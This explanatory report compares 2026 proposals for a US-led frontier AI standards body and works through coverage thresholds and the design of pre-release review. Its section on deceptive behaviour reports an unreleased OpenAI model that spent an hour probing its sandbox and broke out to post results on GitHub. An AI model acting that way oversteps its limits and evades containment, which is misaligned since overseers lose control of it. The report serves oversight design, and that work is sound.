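# Designing a US-led international AI standards body: funding, independence, mandatory rules and pre-release review

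## The proposals and how they differ

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that a single system can write, program, answer questions and operate other software, while an older kind of AI might only play chess or only read X-rays. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later. In mid-2026, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The few companies that build such models are called frontier developers.

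In June and July 2026 the heads of three frontier developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for outside oversight of frontier models. All three gave the United States the leading role and used older institutions as templates. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Altman named several institutions, the best known being the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Hassabis chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the US brokers it polices and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

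None of the three proposed bodies appears to have opened by early December 2026. The closest existing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. It used to be the US AI Safety Institute, and its director resigned in July after three months in the post (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In September, it emerged that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to found a fourth standards body themselves, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

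### Setting a standard, testing, certifying, licensing

News coverage tends to use the word "standards" for four different activities, and much of the difference between the plans is in which of the four they include.

Setting a standard means writing down what counts as good enough. A hypothetical standard might allow a model to give usable help with growing a dangerous pathogen at most once in 1,000 attempts by trained testers. Testing a model against that standard means making the 1,000 attempts and counting how often it gives such help. The result alone doesn't oblige anyone to act. Certifying means that a body with some credibility publicly states that the model met the standard. Customers and insurers might insist on a certificate, but the developer can still sell a model without one. Under licensing, the law forbids release until an authority approves the model, and the authority can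 usually withdraw its approval later.

One organisation can do all of this, or several can divide the work. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 shows how much the division matters, because it provides for an outside evaluator that cannot block deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, treats the power to block deployment as the central question. It contrasts the blueprint with the framework that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government can block or reverse a release. The commentary also objects that most of what OpenAI's scheme would need does not exist yet, and that policymakers, not OpenAI, would have to build much of it. That seems a fair objection to the other plans too.

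### Three plans in five weeks

Amodei published his essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential", on 10 June. Until then, Anthropic had backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, which would make developers disclose how they handle safety. By June, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his evidence was Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which upset the cybersecurity world and convinced him that frontier models carry real risks for banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks, and risks from AI systems acting on their own, to follow fairly soon.

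Anthropic's CEO asks for compulsory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research and development. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop what an AI system does. Automated research is included because AI systems that do research could make the other dangers arrive faster. Qualified third parties would run the tests, and a government agency would have the power to block a model or pull it from the market. Like an aircraft under FAA rules, a model would have to pass a technical inspection before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the release of a model that falls short "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

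The agency in this plan can leave the testing to outside testers, while officials decide what to do about the findings. The government therefore doesn't have to compete with the companies to hire a large technical staff, though it still needs enough people who can tell a good test report from a bad one.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, which compares the three plans, says the agency could block a release immediately, or "from Day 1" in Axios' own words. A general power to keep software off the market would almost certainly need an act of Congress, so the first day could be some way off, and Amodei himself complains in the essay that legislation moves very slowly. The US government did turn out to have a cruder power already. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department required Anthropic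 on 12 June to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which was a poor substitute for a safety test with published criteria.

Altman's proposal starts with an international forum, possibly led by the US, that would set global standards for advanced models. AI executives and heads of state discussed the idea at the G7 summit on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman set it out in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the main passage. The forum would establish accepted standards, provide expert and impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that take part and follow the rules.

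The offer of access would give the rest of the proposal some force, because a country that wanted the best American models would have a reason to join, and a company that broke the rules would presumably lose something it valued. The forum would include government representatives, independent technical experts and others. Altman wants it to act as a check on developers, whose commercial rivalry he thinks can lead to "unsafe racing".

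Axios calls Altman's plan "an IAEA for AI" and describes a forum that certifies countries and companies. Both descriptions slightly simplify what he proposed. Altman cited global aviation safety rules and international financial standards as well as the IAEA, and these work in quite different ways. Certification is Axios' term for what Altman describes as standards, analysis and access.

The plan's weak point is enforcement. SiliconANGLE observes that inspectors can walk around an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. A developer could agree to the forum's rules and secretly develop its models faster than they allow. On the day Altman's article appeared, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the G7 governments to accept the companies' offer of a common standards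 framework, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and that the results were enforceable.

OpenAI's June blueprint is domestic and the forum is international, so it is not obvious how they relate. The most likely reading is that the forum would build on American state and federal law. This reading draws on OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), whose *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes state laws converging on common requirements while the federal government builds a national standard, with both laying the groundwork for a global framework under US leadership.

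Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the most detailed account of an actual organisation, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He proposes that the US set up a standards body as a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, paid for by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for its own members, usually under a government agency. He expects most of the money to come from industry, since the body would have to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large amounts of computing.

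In outline, the body he describes would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as a frontier model, and its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests related to national security, such as whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological threats. Other tests would check for signs of deception or attempts by the model to get around its safety restrictions. After release, the developer would work with the body on any critical weaknesses.

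The tests would change, perhaps every quarter at first, because developers' models soon reach the top score on any fixed test. The body would initially write them in consultation with the developers. Later it would learn to write its own held-out tests, which developers have not seen and so cannot train for. Hassabis also lists good practices the body would encourage among frontier developers, including publishing technical details of their models, vetting key staff and spending enough on safety research.

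Hassabis intends the voluntary phase to be temporary. Once the testing protocol has proved "effective and robust", he writes, formalisation "could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the US market. He doesn't set a date or say who would judge whether the protocol is ready. A developer opposed to mandatory testing could argue for years that the tests were still immature, and because the tests change every few months, it would often have a reasonable argument. He also allows for stricter measures in an emergency, up to having the body coordinate a slowdown among developers.

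Some of the plan's best-known features come from an interview Hassabis gave at the same time. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and said he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year. The essay says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run and modify.

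Hassabis would start with an American organisation that later leads to shared international standards, the opposite order to Altman. Its rules could still cover a frontier model from any country, whether the developer publishes it or keeps it closed. He held the same view in October, when he told a conference in Dublin that the world would "eventually" need an international standards body, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. He said its certification process should be proportionate to the risks and adapt quickly as they change.

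Axios calls the three men's prescriptions "remarkably similar", and on some points they are. All three want outsiders to scrutinise frontier models before public release, and want to leave smaller models alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, probably stated the common ground best in his reaction to Hassabis's essay. He called the framework excellent and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards that feed into policy.

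That covers setting standards and testing, the first two of the four activities, but not what happens to a model that fails. Amodei would have the agency block it. In Hassabis's voluntary phase, the developer could release it anyway, though its reputation might suffer. Later, the developer could not sell it in the United States. Altman's sanction is exclusion from a club, which might worry a small country much more than a company that already has its own frontier model. These differences matter a great deal to anyone who thinks a single release could do serious and irreversible harm.

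Axios notes that the three companies proposing these plans already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics therefore fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. This fear is a reason to look closely at funding and control, though it does not show that the plans are wrong. All three plans contain few details on either subject.

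### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis's proposal is the one the companies took forward. On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea came from his plan for a self-regulatory organisation similar to FINRA. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported this statement and an objection from Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who had accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez did not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but he questioned who would write them.

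Almost everything else reported about the plan comes from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, cites "people familiar with the matter" for its account, including the working name, the launch date (the end of 2026 or early 2027) and the decision to go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeats the main points and says that her outlet had not verified them.

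The three companies first wanted a federally supervised body, and turned to one without government oversight after a draft White House executive order stalled. FINRA is a private regulator supervised by a public one, but under the reported plan SAFA would copy only the private half of that arrangement. The project grew out of an essay by Hassabis, but it no longer includes the federal oversight he asked for in July, which was one of its main parts.

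The fullest second-hand account of SAFA's planned work is 李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. SAFA would support third-party testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary safety promises require in practice. It would also run a system of qualifications for third-party auditors, organisations independent of a developer that check its models or its safety practices. This would be a kind of certification for auditors, but as far as anyone has reported, models would not need SAFA's approval.

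The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with frontier models, and some wanted to add tests to CAISI's. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports similar doubts about CAISI's funding and technical expertise. Nobody had worked out how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. SAFA can be a fairly small office if it only writes standards and vets auditors, but to test frontier models it would need expensive computing and people whom the developers would also like to hire.

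Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers were unlikely to be in the first round and would join only if their models reached the threshold. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to be responsible for its own products. Nobody has described any enforcement powers, so it is unclear what would happen if a Meta model reached the threshold and the company declined to take part.

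The people being considered for senior posts suggest that the companies want political cover from both parties. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, about becoming chief executive. 李 adds that Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, is under discussion for a leading role. The possible scientific advisers she names are Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. But she also reports that nobody had formally contacted some of the people on her list, so it is better evidence of whom the companies want than of who will run SAFA.

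By 4 December 2026, no one had publicly announced a launch, charter or chief executive for SAFA. Attention had meanwhile moved to the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed on 29 September. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is close to SAFA's purpose. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI had already signed up four outside evaluators in November, citing the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The companies are thus choosing their auditors before SAFA, which was going to decide who qualifies as an auditor, has begun operating.

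### The four plans side by side

| | Amodei's agency | Altman's forum | Hassabis's standards body | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Press accounts name no payer | Press accounts name no payer | Mostly industry | No reported budget; the FINRA model suggests member companies |
| Who governs | A US government agency | Governments, independent experts and others, under US leadership | A board with an independent majority, under federal oversight | The industry, without direct federal oversight; leaders undecided |
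| Who tests | Qualified third parties | No named tester; the forum analyses capabilities and risks | The body, with federal agencies, the National Labs and third-party auditors | Third parties; SAFA's own role undecided |
| What is mandatory, and when | Tests in four risk areas; power to block "from Day 1", in Axios' words | Following the rules, as the price of access; no known date | Nothing at first; later a pass before US deployment, with no fixed date | No reported obligation; enforcement undecided |
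| Which countries take part | The US; Axios sees international reach in all three CEOs' plans | Any that join and follow the rules | The US first, covering models from any country; shared standards later | Three US companies to start with; no reported role for other countries |

### Timeline, June to December 2026

- 10 June: Amodei publishes "Policy on the AI Exponential".
- 12 June: The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models.
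- 17 June: AI executives discuss Altman's forum with heads of state at the G7 summit.
- 1 July: Altman sets out the forum in the *Financial Times*.
- 14 July: Hassabis publishes his plan for a standards body.
- 15 September: OpenAI confirms that it is working on such a body with Anthropic and Google.
- 24 September: The Information reports the plan for SAFA.
- 29 September: Six companies sign the White House accord. Five days later President Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate with the federal government on AI, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports.
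- November: Six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, back the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the US, China, Google and Meta have not signed.
- 3 December: Officials and the accord's signatories agree on dates for auditors and internal controls.

The founders of such a body, whether a working group of companies or Congress, have to decide which models and developers it covers, what a pre-release review consists of, and who pays. If the developers pay, the founders need a way to keep the board and technical staff independent of them. The founders also have to choose a federal supervisor, or explain how the body will manage without one, and decide what will turn voluntary review into a legal requirement. Other countries will want to know what they get for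 accepting rules written in Washington, and the IAEA's record is the obvious place to look for an answer.

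## Deciding which models and companies are covered

A standards body needs a written rule for which models it reviews, and developers need to know well before a release whether the rule will apply to them. The rule can be based on what a model can do, how much computing power was used to train it, or the size of the company that built it. Hassabis chose what a model can do, the EU's AI Act relies mainly on training compute, and US state laws add company size.

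### What each kind of threshold measures

Benchmark scores come closest to measuring what people worry about, but someone has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rule applies to a model, and only the developer has the model before release. The body would have to either trust the developer's scores or test many models that turn out to be exempt. The cheapest solution is probably a short screening test that developers run themselves and the body repeats on a sample of models.

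A developer could stay below the cutoff by running the screening test with the model's reasoning time reduced, or without the web search and coding tools that customers will get. It could also leave one of the listed skills out of training and add it in an update after release. OpenAI's blueprint addresses part of this problem by calling for clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation, but it doesn't suggest what those thresholds should be.

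Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a common method is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the result is 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold. An inspector with the data centre's records could check a developer's figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran.

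Compute gives the earliest warning of the three measures, but it is a poor guide to ability. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, is far better than GPT-4, from 2023, yet Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that it took about a quarter of the training compute. Epoch puts GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would leave it outside the Californian definition. It puts Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 5 × 10²⁶, although Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Epoch marks both figures as speculative and gives no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so a body that relied on compute would need the developers' own records. Developers can also keep training compute down by using distillation, which is training a smaller model on a larger one's output, or by having the model reason for longer when it answers, since that computing happens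 after training.

Revenue is the easiest criterion to measure, because an accountant can do it without seeing the model. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois's SB 315 also takes company size into account. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the duties by moving its lab into a small subsidiary. But because the test uses last year's revenue, a fast-growing company can avoid them for up to a year after passing the threshold, and a lab funded by investors may avoid them for much longer. Revenue seems a reasonable way to decide how much paperwork a developer can handle, but it is a very weak indicator of whether a model needs testing.

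### A fixed line and a moving line

A body that uses ability to decide which models are covered must still choose whether to keep its threshold fixed or raise it as the best model improves. Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, shows how much this choice matters. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Suppose that on 1 January 2026 one standards body had set a fixed threshold of 155, just under the best score at the time, and a rival body had decided to cover every model within five points of the leader. The table applies both rules to Epoch's data of 1 September 2026.

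| Rule | Models above the line, 1 January 2026 | Models above the line, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 155 | 1, from OpenAI | 20, from eight developers |
| Within 5 points of the leader | 5, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind (line at 150.1) | 8, from OpenAI and Anthropic (line at 157.5) |

More models passed the fixed threshold because the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By autumn the threshold covered 20 models. OpenAI and Anthropic made 14 of them, and the other six came from Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nineteen of the 20 came out within eight months. If each review took 30 days, the body would have been testing two or three models at any time.

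The moving line saves less work than it appears to in the table. Fifteen models released in 2026 were within five points of the leader on the day they came out, so the rival body would have done 15 reviews instead of 19. The line would also have exempted two of the three companies planning SAFA at times. Anthropic's best model was 0.1 points below it in January, and Google's best was 0.4 points below it in September.

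A moving line is also hard to plan for, because a developer starting a long training run can't know where the line will be when the run ends. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, but Epoch finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. The rule can also stop covering models that are still dangerous. A new model six points better than September's leader, Claude Fable 5, would take all eight models off the list at once, even though they would be no safer than before.

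Both rules are vulnerable to measurement error. Epoch's 90% interval for Moonshot's Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which includes both September lines. Revisions to the index can also change which models are covered. In Epoch's May table, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, but by September their scores had fallen to 152.6 and 154.6. Under the fixed rule, both would have needed a review in the spring and neither in the autumn. A company facing a month's delay would probably contest a difference that small.

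Hassabis writes that the body would update its thresholds to keep pace with AI capabilities, which seems to mean a threshold that moves with the most capable models. A fixed threshold makes more sense for known dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, because the twentieth model that can give such help is as much of a problem as the first. A moving threshold is better for dangers that nobody has identified yet, since these will probably appear first in the most capable models. A body could use both, with a full review for models near the frontier and a short standard test for other models above the fixed threshold.

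### How benchmarks wear out

A threshold on a single benchmark works only while the benchmark still separates good models from ordinary ones. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI published in October 2021, is a typical case. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, finds that models had effectively solved it within 16 months of GPT-3.5's performance in December 2022, or about two and a half years after the test was published. By late 2024 an open model from DeepSeek roughly matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96%. A threshold of 90% would have picked out a handful of leading models at first and almost every serious model by the end. Raising it to 98% wouldn't have helped much, because scores near the top of a test depend partly on mistakes in the questions.

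If the body replaces outdated benchmarks, as Hassabis proposes, it would have to run some older models on both the old and new tests to set an equivalent threshold, because 80% on a harder test doesn't mean the same as 80% on an easier one. A combined index like Epoch's makes this easier, but Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and an unreleased model may not have four independent ones.

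Benchmarks also become less reliable when developers train their models to score well on them. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would mean those models are further behind than their scores suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Once a high score brings legal duties, though, some developers will have a reason to make their models score lower.

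### Open-weight models

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters it has published. If a tester finds a serious flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work, and users with some technical skill can train the safety restrictions out of them. Amodei's proposed power to reverse a release would therefore do little for open-weight models. Review before release matters more for them than for closed models, which their developers can patch or switch off.

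Open-weight models reach each kind of line at a different time. In May, Epoch estimated that the best of them had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January 2026. In the worked example, the first closed model passed 155 in December 2025, and the first open-weight model, Kimi K3, passed it about seven months later, in July 2026. Kimi K3 fell less than 0.2 points short of the moving line, but with an average gap of eight points, most open-weight models would fall well short. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were each trained with around half the European compute threshold or less. A revenue rule would depend on who owns the model, so it would cover Alibaba's open-weight models but might not cover a start-up's.

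These models can still do harm even though they are behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October, of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In a separate test, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A body that reviewed only the models nearest the frontier could easily have missed GLM-5.3.

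On 4 August, however, the White House told the leading American developers that its voluntary testing programme would not apply to open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Amodei had wanted mandatory reviews for both open and closed models. OpenAI's position is less clear. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, warns against frontier safety rules becoming "open-weights policy by another name" and argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier. That is true, but the rule still has to deal with open models that do reach the frontier, and Kimi K3 came close.

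### Models from abroad

A US body can't send inspectors to Moonshot's offices in Beijing or make the company hand over a model before release. After release, it can download an open-weight model on the first day and test it without anyone's permission, and it can usually test a closed foreign model as a paying customer. To act on a bad result, it needs the help of the government or the American companies that host and use the model.

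Washington has discussed applying that pressure through official security warnings, supply-chain rules, legal liability for American hosts and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to deal with, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. The government can also use its own purchasing. The administration has barred civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products, according to The Insider's *Администрация Трампа собирается обязать компании США раскрывать использование китайских ИИ-моделей*. OpenAI's blueprint would go further by keeping any frontier model without a recognised safety evaluation off government systems. This might persuade European developers to submit their models for evaluation, but Chinese developers have few federal contracts to lose.

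Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reported on 28 August that the White House was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models, over the objections of Nvidia and other technology companies. Senior officials had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, but the administration backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, noted that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation. In November officials were discussing a much milder requirement that American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration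 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* cites Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, as an example, and says it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

A ban would have had limited safety benefits, because criminals inside and outside the United States could still download the models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, expects scaring the big cloud companies away from Chinese models to only push start-ups to "sketchier providers". A narrower rule could let large American hosts offer a foreign frontier model only after the body had tested it. That would at least give the test some consequence, but it wouldn't cover private copies.

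### Start-ups, academics and the prestige of being covered

Nearly everyone wants to exempt start-ups and academics, but the proposals define the exemption differently. Hassabis exempts non-frontier models, which he says might come from start-ups or academia, so a start-up whose model reached the thresholds would have to follow the same process as Google. Lehane wants the rules to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and not to small developers or researchers working far from the frontier. It is unclear whether his rules would cover a small company with a frontier model.

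Moonshot is one such company. The Straits Times calls it a start-up, and its Kimi K3 scored higher on Epoch's index than anything Google had released by September. Thinking Machines, a young American company, released a model in July that scored about as well as GPT-5 had a year earlier. Universities rarely have the computing to train a frontier model from scratch, but a university group could train an open-weight one further on, say, virology data. Hassabis's version of the exemption suits these cases better, because the danger comes from the model. The cost of a review is a problem for a small developer, but the body could lower its fees or provide the computing without waiving the review.

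Hassabis also claims that the "Frontier Lab" designation would carry "significant prestige" and that any organisation could earn it. This may well be true in the voluntary phase. The designation would require little of a developer beyond giving testers early access, and it could help a lesser-known company recruit staff and win customers. Some developers might inflate their scores to qualify, but this would be fairly harmless because it would bring more models under review.

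The leading companies have less to gain from the frontier label, because people already know they are at the frontier. Meta has enough money and good enough models to want the label, but Zuckerberg's rejection of shared standards suggests that prestige alone won't persuade it to join. Once the tests become mandatory, the label will also carry the risk of a delayed or failed release, so a developer whose model scores just above the threshold may well prefer to score just below it.

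## Reviewing a model before release

Once a model is above the threshold, the body has to test it and reach a verdict before the planned release date. Hassabis would give the body up to 30 days. The length of the review window was already contentious in Washington. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reports that an earlier draft of the June executive order on advanced AI had a much longer window.

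Hassabis lists the dangers to test for, but he doesn't describe the steps between submission and verdict or mention appeals. One workable timetable would allow three days for submission and access, 15 for testing, five for the report and decision, and seven for an appeal. Each step involves choices that the founders should probably make before the first model arrives, because afterwards every choice will help or hurt a particular company.

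### Submission and access

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the version they submit for review may differ from the one customers get a month later. Freezing the submitted version would prevent the developer from fixing faults, including safety faults, during that month, but allowing changes may mean the body approves a version that is never released. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes, require the developer to log them, and repeat a sample of the tests on the final version.

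The body also has to choose which settings to test. GPT-5.6 came as three models of different sizes, and the largest, Sol, had a "max" setting for longer reasoning and an "ultra" mode that hands parts of a job to helper agents. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that all three models got much better at cyberattack tasks when they had more time to reason. A review at the default setting would therefore have understated what an attacker could do by giving the model more time. Testing at the strongest setting on sale is safer, even though it makes every test slower and more expensive.

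The body needs to test a model both with and without its safeguards, the protections built into or around it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is for a small group of trusted partners. Testing without safeguards measures what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting past every safeguard, while testing with them measures what an ordinary customer could do. The second test alone might give the same score to a very dangerous model with excellent safeguards and a harmless model with none. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards matters most, because users can remove them.

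The developer can let testers connect to the model on its own servers, or it can give the standards body a copy to run on the body's machines. A copy gives testers more freedom but makes the body an attractive target for spies. A remote connection is safer in that respect, but the developer could read the test questions in its logs. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. Without an exemption from that policy, a body testing Fable remotely would be giving Anthropic its held-out tests.

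Some help from the developer's staff is still useful, because they know how to get the best performance out of their model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises government testers early access to models and safeguards, and technical staff to work alongside them. The body could accept such help with setup but keep the developer's staff away from the held-out tests.

### Testing for cyber, biological and deceptive behaviour

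Cyber tests are the easiest to mark. Testers give the model software with a known flaw, ask it to write an attack, and check whether the attack works. They still have to decide how much of an attack counts. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could identify bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI therefore placed the model below its "Critical" level for cyber risk. A stricter examiner could have failed a model for supplying the building blocks, reasoning that a skilled criminal can do the rest.

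Biological tests are harder because testers shouldn't grow a dangerous pathogen to find out whether a model can help someone do it. They have to rely on substitutes, such as questions about the steps where amateurs usually go wrong, or trials that compare how volunteers with and without the model do at laboratory work on a harmless organism. The questions can be completed in 15 days, but a proper laboratory trial probably can't, so the body would have to run such trials on earlier models and use the written tests to judge whether a new model is much better. Hassabis would bring in the US National Labs for this work, which have the security clearances and the specialists.

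To check for deceptive behaviour, testers give the model a long task in a simulated workplace, with some opportunity to break a rule or hide a mistake, and see what it does. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a real example of the kind of behaviour they would look for. An unreleased OpenAI model had received conflicting instructions about where to post the result of an experiment. One instruction named GitHub, a public website for code, but the model was working in a sandbox, a computing environment without access to the open internet. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then used them to reach GitHub and post the result, which a five-minute test would have missed. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor an agent's behaviour over a whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something malicious.

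The body should base its verdict on held-out tests where possible, but these become less reliable with use, because the developer learns a little from each result and some of the questions may leak. The body could retire some of these tests every quarter, when Hassabis expects it to update its tests anyway, and publish the retired ones so that outsiders can judge their quality.

### How many runs are enough

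AI models don't behave the same way every time, so a single clean run proves very little. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if a behaviour never appears in 300 runs, its true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

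The time this takes depends on the length of each run. ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI used on GPT-5.6, has time limits of two and six hours. The numbers in the table are slightly rounded and based on six-hour runs around the clock.

| Upper bound on the rate | Clean runs needed | Total hours | Parallel runs, using all 30 days | Parallel runs, using 15 test days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
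| 5% | 60 | 360 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,800 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 18,000 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 180,000 | 250 | 500 |

The 1% row requires only five copies of the model running in parallel, which is manageable, but it covers just one behaviour in one situation. Testing 20 behaviours, each with and without safeguards, would take 12,000 runs, or 200 copies running in parallel for 15 days. If two or three models were under review at once, as the fixed threshold in the earlier example implied, the body would need 400 to 600 copies. The cost depends on the price of computing and is a matter for the body's budget.

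With so many tests, some results will be wrong by chance. If the true failure rate were 1% for all 40 combinations of behaviour and safeguards, about two of them would still show no failures in 300 runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%. To get back below 1%, the testers would need about 475 runs in total with no second failure, and at five runs in parallel the extra 175 would take nearly nine days. They would also have to set the rule for extra runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks acceptable invalidates the 95% confidence level.

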